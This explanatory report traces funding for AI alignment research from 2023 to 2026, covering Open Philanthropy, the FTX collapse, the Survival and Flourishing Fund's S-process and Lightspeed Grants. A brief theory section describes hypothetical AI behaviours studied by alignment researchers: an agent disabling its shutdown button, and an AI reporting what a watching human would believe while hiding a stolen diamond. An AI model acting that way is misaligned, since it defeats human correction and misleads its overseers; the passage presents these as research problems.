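# New funders of technical and theoretical alignment research, 2023 to 2025

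## What gap in alignment funding opened after 2022?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their designers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes governance (laws, standards and company policies for AI) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). AI companies employ some alignment researchers and pay them out of revenue or investment. Most of the others, who work at non-profits, in university groups or alone, have depended on philanthropy. Up to 2022, a few donors supplied most of that money.

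The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It began supporting work on AI risk in 2015. It only recommends grants, and the money comes mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. That distinction seemed a formality until 2024. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in August 2026, made small grants, typically about $25,000, often to people working without an employer, but in 2022 it got about 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy. There were also windfalls, such as the $15.6 million that an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave in 2021 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that did much of the early mathematical work on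 alignment.

A minority of Open Philanthropy's money went to AI. It recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, by its chief executive (Berger, 2023). About 30% of its giving up to that point had gone to a portfolio covering AI, pandemics and similar risks.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A second donor of comparable ambition arrived in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund to spend on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future. By August the fund had made roughly $32 million of AI safety grants, though some of that money may never have reached the recipients. The grants included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine, a mathematician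 at Cornell.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund had resigned the day before. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." The bankruptcy process could also reclaim money that the fund had paid to grantees in the previous three months.

The collapse also removed money that nobody had yet promised. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, "very wrongly, in hindsight" (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*), and the loss led it to cut its estimate of future philanthropy for catastrophic risks by more than half. By default, it assumes that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic, so if total spending halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. On that reasoning, its own money had become more useful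 in the field, and it decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough grants.

In the short run, however, applicants faced a higher bar at Open Philanthropy, which raised the minimum expected good per dollar it required of a grant and kept it there. It had also paused new commitments in the portfolio until early 2023. Its assets fell by about half during 2022 and had regained about half of the loss by March 2024. It invited applications from stranded Future Fund grantees and funded some of them. But Berger conceded that its grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not increased much in 2023, although its staff had grown.

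The field now depended largely on one donor, Good Ventures. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It often provided 80% of the funding for organisations it was willing to support, which Todd called an extreme degree of centralisation.

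### Less money for technical work, and more of it for evaluations

Berger's reviews give no total for AI alone, so the yearly figures have to come from other people's analyses of Open Philanthropy's public list of grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 forum post, sorts all the grants filed under AI risk by topic, excluding policy. Technical grants other than evaluations came to $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. The projection for 2024 was $10.8 million, 83% below the 2022 figure.

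These numbers are rough because the writer sorted most grants by title alone and expected errors. A tally by another method puts all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023, including governance, at about $46 million. That leaves so little for governance that the two counts must use different criteria for which grants to include. Yearly totals are also uneven because a multi-year grant counts entirely toward the year it was awarded. For example, a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley counts entirely toward 2021. A 30% drop between 2022 and 2023 could be due to this effect. The drop to 2024 is much harder to explain this way, even allowing for the 2024 figure being a projection made before the year ended.

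Evaluations accounted for much of the difference. In 2024 they received about $19 million, or 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy had by then granted for technical work. Most of that $19 million came through one request for proposals (a funder's call for applications on topics it has chosen) on benchmarks for language models.

One reason for this turn was that governments began to write AI laws and set up safety institutes after ChatGPT. Berger took this as evidence that policy work had become far more tractable. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy since its founding, went on leave in March 2023 to work on safety standards that might keep dangerous systems from release, and later left for good. Evaluations served the same end, since they test whether systems meet a standard. Even before this, one of the open calls that led to Open Philanthropy grants in 2022 was for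 alignment projects working with deep learning systems, the kind of AI that companies were building.

Staffing limited Open Philanthropy's funding at least as much as conviction did. Between 2019 and 2022 its grants on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the number of staff who handled them only doubled. In 2023 only one person, Ajeya Cotra, worked primarily on technical AI safety grants. Peter Favaloro, who later built up the technical team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, but he added that when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to take money. If he is right, part of the gap was a shortage of proposals, or at least of proposals that his colleagues recognised as excellent. Open Philanthropy later hired more staff, and in 2025 it opened a large call for technical research.

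### What Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures stopped funding

Funding totals do not show who lost support, but one documented case is Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley non-profit that runs LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment theorists publish. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did, a last payment to give it time to find other donors. The withdrawal was therefore partial, and LessWrong kept its funding for the time being.

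The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, lost Open Philanthropy's support altogether. It received $4 million in April 2023. That October it received a final $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Five months later, Berger's review listed the center's public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI among the year's achievements of Open Philanthropy's grantees, so a lack of visible results is unlikely to explain the exit.

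In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It cited its leaders' limited time and energy, and stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It told affected grantees that the decision was not a judgment on the value of their work. It did not publish a list of the sub-causes. If its yearly grantmaking is the roughly $750 million that Berger gives for Open Philanthropy, they received at most about $38 million a year across all causes, including farm animal welfare.

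That is a small share of one foundation's budget, but for some groups it was nearly all their funding. Todd's own list of what lost support includes the rationality community, a loose movement devoted to clearer reasoning that produced much early alignment work, and within it LessWrong, Lightcone, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. The list also includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, and research on whether digital minds could have moral standing. The exit that began at Lightcone in 2023 was therefore complete a year later. Todd guessed that many of the organisations outside Good Ventures' remit had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He helped to choose grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, where he thought these organisations faced a bar one and a half to three times higher than other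 applicants.

Theoretical alignment research missed out on funding for two reasons. MIRI, the institution most closely tied to it, belonged to a category that the donors had stopped funding. Open Philanthropy judged most other work in agent foundations, the part of theory that studies what agents, goals and decisions are, not strong enough to fund. Todd said that Open Philanthropy could be wrong and that some of this work might still deserve funding.

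People disagreed about how much a refusal from Open Philanthropy showed about a project's merit. Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI governance grants there and posts as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy, but he said that even in that area good opportunities were scarcer than money. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and so had a stake, replied that outsiders could once read a refusal as the staff's opinion of a project, but no longer could because the donors now excluded areas for reasons of their own. Muehlhauser said this had never been true, since the staff disagreed among themselves and never decided by majority vote. On either account, an outsider cannot safely infer from the lack of a grant that the work was poor. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing again to consider digital minds and a wider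 range of right-of-centre AI policy.

### Theoretical work, and why it is hard to fund

Theoretical alignment research uses proof or conceptual argument to work out what would make an AI system safe. In an old example, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected score. It scores outcomes by one function, U_N, if its shutdown button is not pressed, and by another, U_S, if it is. The agent gains by disabling the button if it expects a higher score from U_N, and by pressing the button itself if it expects a higher score from U_S. In 2015 MIRI researchers examined a natural fix, adding a correction to U_S equal to the difference between the two expectations. The agent then expects the same score either way and has no incentive to interfere with the button. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working, or to build one into any new system it creates.

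Agent foundations also covers reasoning with limited time. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner immediately sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no machine can do. It therefore doesn't explain what probability a computer should give to the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7 before it has worked out the digit. In 2016, MIRI researchers answered this question with an algorithm whose probabilities behave like market prices. No trading strategy that a computer can run in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profit against those prices while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that this guarantee is possible.

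Other theoretical work starts from how engineers train models today. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, another Berkeley non-profit, asked its readers to imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be in place. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but if people reward the answers that look right to them, "the diamond is there" scores as well as the truth. The problem is how to train the system to report what it knows instead of what a person watching the screen would believe.

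Sceptics of such work say that today's models are neural networks shaped by training, not maximisers of a written formula, and that experiments correct mistakes faster than argument does. Its defenders reply that the vault problem arises precisely when people can no longer check the answers, so experiments where they still can check them may mislead. The disagreement depends on how far results from current models will carry over to much more capable ones, which no grantmaker in 2023 could know.

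Theoretical alignment research is hard to fund, even for a sympathetic funder. A proof about idealised agents may have no use for a decade, or ever, whereas a benchmark yields scores within months. Few people can judge the proposals, because this requires understanding the mathematics and having a view on whether it applies to real AI. A funder with one technical grantmaker will probably rely on reputation or decline. Universities offer little support because the work falls between mathematics, philosophy and computer science and fits none of those departments' hiring priorities. Many theorists therefore work alone or in tiny groups, and Todd singled out individual grants and organisations needing less than $250,000 as what Open Philanthropy could most easily miss.

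### How to count theory grants, and what would count as restored

A grant counts as core theory if it funds mathematical or conceptual alignment research that does not depend on experiments with current models. If the recipient combines such research with experiments, training or other work, the full grant goes into a separate total for mixed theory. Splitting each grant would be more exact, but few recipients publish the budgets needed to do so. The core total will therefore somewhat understate theory funding, and the two totals combined will overstate it.

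The Alignment Research Center is a borderline case in 2023. It housed both the theorists who worked on problems like the vault and a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. The testing team became a separate organisation, METR, at the end of that year. An unrestricted grant to the center in 2023 counts as mixed theory. A grant for the testing team alone, such as the $325,000 it received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, counts as neither. Money for LessWrong also counts as neither because it pays for a website, even though theorists publish there.

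Whether later funders closed the gap depends on how much they gave, what kind of work they funded, who could apply, and how long the support lasted. The amount to match is the $62.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2022 for technical work other than evaluations, plus whatever the Future Fund would have gone on to give. Only money that would not otherwise have reached the field counts toward that amount. A new fund that passes on money its donors would have given to the field anyway may choose better grants, but it does not increase the total.

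A funder could match that sum entirely with grants for experiments and evaluations, so the kind of work needs a separate test, for which the core theory count matters most. Eligibility also needs its own test, because some funders can pay only universities or registered charities. An independent researcher (someone without a salaried post at a university, company or established institute) can get money from these funders only through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on the person's behalf.

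The length of a funder's grants matters, as does whether the funder was still making them in 2026, but both are easy to overlook in a year of good announcements. The Future Fund existed for nine months. People have worked on the off-switch problem for more than ten years, and a grant of six months or a year covers little more than the time it takes to get to know such a problem and apply for the next grant.

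## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, and what did it fund?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had been making grants for three years when the FTX Future Fund collapsed, and it was still making them in 2026. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, given through another charity. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications and finds outside experts to evaluate them, and its donors then decide what to give. Most of the money has come from Tallinn, but other donors have joined some rounds, including Dustin Moskovitz in 2026. A small company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, runs the rounds and writes the software.

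According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million in its two 2022 rounds. It distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The fund grew in the same years that Open Philanthropy's technical grants shrank. Its unusual method of choosing grants partly determined how much of this growth reached theorists.

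### The S-process

In the fund's S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), each evaluator, called a Recommender, draws a curve for each applicant showing how much the next dollar is worth at every level of funding. The curve usually starts high and falls as the applicant moves on to less useful spending. It reaches zero where the evaluator thinks more money would do no good. This differs from averaging a committee's scores, which tends to fund whatever most members like fairly well.

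According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the software turns these curves into grants by having the evaluators take turns. At each turn, it allocates some money where that evaluator's curves show the highest value. The funder similarly has a curve for each evaluator, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct another dollar, so evaluators the funder trusts more direct more money.

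Suppose a funder has $400,000, and a theorist, a laboratory that tests AI models and a policy group each ask for $200,000. To keep the arithmetic short, the funder gives out the money in instalments of $100,000. Two evaluators, Ann and Ben, value the instalments as follows.

| Instalment | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist, first $100,000 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Theorist, second $100,000 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
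| Laboratory, first $100,000 | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Laboratory, second $100,000 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Policy group, first $100,000 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Policy group, second $100,000 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

The funder puts a value of 9 on the first instalment that Ann directs and 5 on her second. Ben's instalments are valued at 8, 7, 6 and 4. The four highest values are Ann's 9 and Ben's 8, 7 and 6, so Ann directs $100,000 and Ben $300,000. Ann gives hers to the theorist. Ben gives his first and third instalments to the laboratory and his second to the policy group. The theorist and the policy group each get $100,000, and the laboratory gets $200,000.

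A committee using the averages would fund the four highest numbers in the last column, which all belong to the laboratory and the policy group, and the theorist would get nothing. In the S-process, Ben's zero does not cancel Ann's ten, because his curves determine only how the money he directs is spent. An applicant therefore needs only one enthusiast, provided the funder gives that person some money to direct. If the funder had valued Ann's first instalment at 3, below Ben's fourth, Ben would have directed all $400,000 and the theorist would again have got nothing.

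The software's first results are a draft. The evaluators meet, vote on which applicants to discuss, debate them and redraw their curves, and the software recalculates. Ann might learn that the theorist already has a salary for the coming year, lower her curve and move her $100,000 to the laboratory. Meanwhile, the funder revises the curves for the evaluators. After the last meeting, the funder can still adjust the amounts or make grants that the process did not endorse. A funder can also act earlier. Before the second round of 2023 ended, Tallinn decided on his own to give $1 million to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the S-process later recommended $223,000.

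The fund acknowledges that the method favours applicants whom "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Evaluators can publicly disown a grant they object to. The fund then marks it with an asterisk, but the recommendation stands. In 2025 at least two evaluators disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company.

### Speculation Grants, tracks and matching pledges

The S-process takes months, and since 2024 the main round has run once a year. Applicants who need money sooner can ask for a Speculation Grant, an advance that a single person trusted by the fund can approve. About 40 people have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for these grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began.

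If the S-process later recommends more than the applicant received as an advance, the fund pays the difference. If it recommends less, the applicant keeps the advance and gets nothing more. In 2024 the evaluators recommended only $32,000 for an Australian National University laboratory that studies machine intelligence and moral theory, but the laboratory had already been promised $480,000.

Applicants also usually need a Speculation Grant to get into the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have received one, and over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had. A theorist therefore usually needs one supporter to approve this advance funding and another among the evaluators.

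In 2024 the fund split its evaluators into tracks, with six people on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. Applicants can flag a proposal for the two smaller tracks, but every track may fund any eligible applicant, and an applicant's recommendation is the sum of what the tracks give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) acknowledges that evaluators funded applicants outside their own track so often that the distinction had lost much of its meaning. The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million that year, almost as much as the Main Track and far more than the estimated $2 million to $4 million. Applications flagged for freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all tracks together, so the Freedom Track had become a second general panel.

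A simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, also allocates a share of the money. Its curves average those of the human evaluators, scaled so that each person has equal influence, and it would fund the applicants in the last column of the example. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a Berkeley research non-profit that many evaluators evidently liked but few ranked first.

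In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, which pay an organisation a set amount for each dollar it raises from other donors, up to a limit and before a deadline. The organisation chooses the rate, from $0.25 to $4 per outside dollar. Applicants that accept part of their money this way get a boost in the allocation, because the software counts the good that the outside money would do. A lower rate should therefore earn a bigger boost, but the organisation must raise more to collect the full pledge. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose $0.25 and would have to raise almost $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000. Of the 2025 recommendations, $9.71 million depended on matching.

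In 2025, for example, the evaluators recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages all twelve evaluators, gave nothing. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, both sat on the Main Track that year, so the Freedom Track money did not come from them. At least one of the three people on the Freedom Track must have rated MIRI very highly, and that was enough. In 2024 the Freedom Track was MIRI's only source in the round, and it gave $54,000.

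Most of the 2025 sum was also conditional, since a pledge of $1,392,000 required MIRI to raise the same amount elsewhere by the end of December 2025. The remaining $215,000 was a Speculation Grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full grant list now marks as a matching pledge too.

None of this money counts as theory funding, because general support pays for an organisation's current work, and MIRI had by then turned from technical research to public communication and policy. Counting the grant would nearly double the year's total for core theory.

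### What the rounds add up to

The yearly totals include more than the S-process, and they leave out one large item. The table shows how they fit together.

| Year | What the fund distributed | Sum | Fund's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First-half round, $21M; second-half round without Lightspeed Grants, $11.7M | $32.7M | $33M |
| 2024 | Main round, $19.9M; hardware round, $4.1M; Initiative Committee, $16.6M | $40.6M | $41M |
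| 2025 | Main round, $34.9M | $34.9M | $35M |
| 2026 | Main round, $63.6M | $63.6M | $64M |

Recommendations from the S-process totalled $9.16 million in the second half of 2023. The $11.7 million in the table also includes Speculation Grants that exceeded the recommendations and Tallinn's grant to Tegmark's group. The fund announced $21.29 million because Tallinn asked it to include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that he also financed. The yearly total matches only if that money is left out.

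In 2024 the fund recommended $19.01 million in its main round, and Speculation Grants above the recommended amounts brought the total to $19.86 million. The fund also ran a round for hardware that would let outsiders verify how AI chips are used. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts that round's cost at $4.1 million. Tallinn paid $2.7 million of this, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, paid $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson paid $0.4 million.

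A small committee granted the other $16.6 million, about 40% of the 2024 total, without using the S-process. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, the committee takes no applications. Tallinn and two advisers discuss ideas, and two to five anonymous voters approve or reject them. The committee made 28 grants that year, and the largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

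The committee nonetheless gave more than the main round did to two groups that Open Philanthropy had dropped. The Center for AI Safety received $1.15 million from the main round in 2024 and $1.3 million from the committee. Lightcone Infrastructure received $513,500 from the round and $1.72 million from the committee, not counting a grant for hardware prototypes. The Center for AI Safety's support fell to $434,000 in 2025, all of it from a Speculation Grant that exceeded the $289,000 the evaluators recommended.

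The Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in its 2025 round. The table's figure also includes $0.59 million in Speculation Grants. If grantees are classified by their work over the previous two years, about $29.4 million, or 86% of the $34.33 million, went to AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, mainly through SecureBio and its sister project SecureDNA, and other global catastrophes received about $0.2 million. The remaining $2.1 million went to other areas, including forecasting, fertility and longevity.

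Most of the AI money went to work other than alignment research. In 2025, eight recommendations exceeded $1 million and together made up a third of the round. They went to the AI Futures Project (forecasts of AI development), the AI Policy Institute (polling and advocacy), MIRI, SecureDNA, Lightcone, Palisade Research (demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour and public communication), the RAND Corporation's technology and security centre, and PIBBSS. Of these, only PIBBSS, which brings scientists from other fields into alignment, mainly supported alignment research.

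### How much went to theory

The published tables list each grant's recipient and amount, and the stated purpose is nearly always "general support". Counting theory grants therefore requires classifying them by what each recipient is known to do.

In 2025 the following grants count as core theory:

- Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician long associated with MIRI, received $593,000 for a research programme on reasoning and concepts.
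- John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000) work together on when different minds will form the same concepts.
- James Payor received $202,000 for research on the foundations of formal verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires.
- The Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, received $244,000 in two grants.
- CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, received $140,000 to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn.
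- Live Theory, a conceptual project, received $128,000.

These total $1.8 million, or 5.2% of the round. Live Theory is the least certain entry, and without it the share is 4.9%. Two other recipients, Medronho ($564,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000), count as neither kind of theory because the fund does not describe their work. If both were core theory, the share would be 8%.

Another $2.2 million went to mixed theory. PIBBSS received $1,014,000, and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which studies how AI systems and people interact, received $706,000. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural network training, received $276,000. The Topos Institute, which develops category theory and modelling software, received $220,000. Core and mixed theory together received 11.7% of the round.

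A year earlier the sums were much smaller. Two of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) were for core theory: $197,000 for the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team had by then left to form METR, and $103,000 for Eisenstat. This count excludes a further $135,000 for AGI Inherent Non-Safety because that project, though conceptual, aims to show that no sufficiently general AI could ever be made safe.

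The next table sets these rounds beside 2026. The largest core grant in that year was $1,019,000 for Dovetail, an agent foundations group.

| Round | Recommended | Core theory | Mixed theory | Core share | Core and mixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $19.01M | $0.30M | $0.69M | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 2025 | $34.33M | $1.80M | $2.22M | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| 2026 | $63.13M | $1.95M | $4.44M | 3.1% | 10.1% |

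Funding for core theory grew sixfold between 2024 and 2025 but barely grew in 2026, although the round nearly doubled in size. Dovetail received more than half of the 2026 core theory funding. Moskovitz, the new donor, gave all but about $150,000 of it.

In the second half of 2023, the S-process recommended no grants for core theory. The only core theory grant listed under the fund itself was a $275,000 Speculation Grant to Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group. Lightspeed Grants, which set its amounts first, had already funded several theorists.

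In 2025, core theorists received $703,000 from the Main Track, $750,000 from the Freedom Track and $342,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, so they did not depend on a single enthusiastic recommender. The $342,000 was nearly 10% of everything the simulated average directed, about twice the share that core theorists received from the human tracks. The mixed groups were in a much weaker position because 95% of their money came from the Freedom Track. With three different people on that track, PIBBSS could have lost almost its whole grant.

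Much of the money for mixed theory was also conditional. Matching pledges made up $1.53 million of the $2.2 million, and PIBBSS was guaranteed only $20,000 unless it raised funds elsewhere. Core theory had one matching pledge, $70,000 for Live Theory. The total for core theory is therefore close to what researchers could spend, while the mixed theory total is an upper limit.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports how the round's funding curves would have allocated another $15 million. Among the theorists, Payor would have received $40,000 more. Eisenstat is not on the list, so any increase for him would have been under both $100,000 and a tenth of his request. Timaeus would have gained $450,000 and METR $1.21 million. The previous year's report, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process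 Round* (2024), did a similar calculation for another $10 million, of which the Alignment Research Center would have received $110,000 and Eisenstat $130,000.

By 2025, the evaluators' curves showed little value in giving individual theorists more money. The evaluators thought one mathematician with a salary and a few collaborators could use only so much. Based on these figures, the fund's support for core theory could grow mainly through applications from new theorists or groups, as Dovetail's 2026 grant suggests.

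Theorists also had little assurance of repeat funding. The Alignment Research Center was funded in 2024 but does not appear in the 2025 round, and CORAL was funded in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. Eisenstat's support rose from $103,000 to $593,000, then fell to $500,000. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a grant recommendation for Wentworth that it had already announced, citing public statements of his that it called "contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors will not pay the rest.

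### Complaints about the 2026 round

In mid-2026, before the fund had settled that year's grants, a Main Track evaluator published the most detailed criticism of the process, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The evaluator thought the fund clearly did good and liked the basic idea of several evaluators competing for the funder's trust, but guessed that the grants delivered only somewhat more than half the value that a better system could get from the same money.

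Much of the complaint is about time. The fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took far longer. One task gave them an hour to skim 150 to 200 applications and score each from 0 to 4, or about 20 seconds per application. The applications were so long that the author probably read none in full, and evaluators often worked from AI summaries. The software lost some of the evaluators' notes. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision.

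A more serious criticism is that the curves did not always reflect what evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator had drawn curves implying that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them when the author objected. The author suspected that most evaluators did not understand how matching pledges worked, and that several had left the settings at their defaults. If so, the published recommendations, which are given to the nearest thousand dollars, are less precise than they appear. An evaluator from the round, possibly the one who set the $1.7 million limit, endorsed the whole post but thought the limit had made more sense in context.

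Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied in the comments and disputed several facts. Evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, he wrote, and they had tools for dividing up the work. The bug that had made the skimming impossible to finish affected three proposals, and his team fixed it within a day of the report. The edit log showed one of the author's notes reverted and three cut short. He defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless proposals. As evidence of speed, he cited more than $8 million in Speculation Grants approved that April and May.

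The reply addresses the complaint about slowness reasonably well, at least for applicants with small needs, but it does less to address the quality of the judgments. Ashkie confirmed that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year, while the rest of the required work stayed the same. Skimming works worst for proposals that take longest to understand, including mathematical ones. An evaluator who already knows the field can compensate for this, so the choice of evaluators matters more for theory than for most other work.

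The author also pointed out that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. Evaluators change, most are new to the job, and they lack the information that professional grantmakers have. This may explain some of the swings in support for the theorists.

Part of the criticism proved correct over the following months. On 9 September Ashkie wrote that the 2026 process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also disclosed that his company had declined to handle some applications evaluators had recommended. The company says it will not work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and will not recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

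For disputed cases, the fund consulted a panel of nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, each of which could give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The fund says that the panel cannot make decisions, and that its own earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants. An enthusiast's backing was therefore no longer always enough in 2026, because the company itself could refuse to pass on a recommendation.

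The same round again far exceeded its estimate. The fund had predicted $14 million to $28 million and recommended $63.13 million. The Freedom Track directed $31.22 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka of Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons, a competing version of Tallinn's S-process with shorter applications and, eventually, monthly rounds. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors matched it.

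## What did the fast-grant programmes, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, pay for?

Lightspeed Grants ran once, in the summer of 2023. It was Oliver Habryka's first attempt at a quicker version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Lightcone Commons is his second. Manifund began giving individual experts budgets for AI safety grants at about the same time as Lightspeed. Both teams were reacting to slow funding decisions. Small applicants could wait months for an answer, partly because each donor held back to see whether another would pay first, and the loss of the FTX Future Fund had made the waits longer.

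### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, ran Lightspeed Grants, and Jaan Tallinn was the main donor. They planned to give away $5 million. Applicants had a month, until 6 July, to ask for between $5,000 and $5 million. Habryka expected the form to take one or two hours, and his team held a weekly video call where people could fill it in together. He promised an answer within 60 days. Applicants in a hurry could ask for an answer within 14 days. The people who make Speculation Grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund looked at those applications and could fund them from their own budgets.

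Habryka described Lightspeed Grants as a kind of spin-off from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, meant to create some competition for it. Two differences mattered to small applicants. Lightspeed accepted individuals and projects with no charity behind them, and arranged for Hack Club Bank, a fiscal sponsor, to receive the money when necessary. It also had about five evaluators of its own, none of whom took part in the fund's rounds before or after, so a project that applied to both was evaluated by two separate groups.

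Lightspeed's evaluators drew curves as in the S-process, but the software combined them differently. It first worked out what each evaluator would pay for with their own budget if nobody else took part. Where several evaluators had covered the same part of an applicant's request, it refunded the surplus, and they spent the refunds on their next choices. It repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund.

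Suppose Ann and Ben each direct $100,000, and both would give all of it to a laboratory that needs $100,000. The software takes $50,000 from each, so Ann can give her other $50,000 to a theorist whom Ben would never support. The more the evaluators agree about popular applicants, the more money each has left for personal favourites.

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totalling $150 million at the amounts applicants would normally want and $350 million at the most they could use. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that he would have made by the standards of his earlier work for other funds, and he thought he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, roughly half to two-thirds of what he had already judged worth funding.

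He recalled that the decisions came on time or a week or two late. At least one applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months because the decision email had bounced.

### The two tranches and the footnotes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for the second half of 2023 lists Lightspeed's grants in a column beside the fund's own. They came in two tranches. The first, about $5.67 million, went to 68 recipients. The second, about $3.95 million, increased many of those grants and added 27 new recipients. This fits Habryka's account that more money arrived after the first decisions and his team reversed some of its rejections.

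The headline sum slightly overstates what Lightspeed added. Four recipients already held Speculation Grants larger than their second tranche would have been, so, according to the footnotes, they did not receive it. The largest cancelled sum was $297,818 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, which kept an $885,000 Speculation Grant instead. The others were $76,000 for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford; $55,000 for Orthogonal, an agent foundations group; and $22,125 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Without these four sums, Lightspeed's contribution was about $9.17 million.

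Orthogonal kept its $438,000 from the first tranche and also received the $275,000 Speculation Grant, for a total of $713,000.

### Who received the Lightspeed money

The 95 grants covered a wide range of subjects. FAR AI was to get $472,577, a project on AI safety litigation $404,200 and Palisade Research $401,627. Other grants included $60,000 for "Vegan Nutrition" and $72,000 for a company that makes a bacterium intended to prevent tooth decay. Some were for only $1,000.

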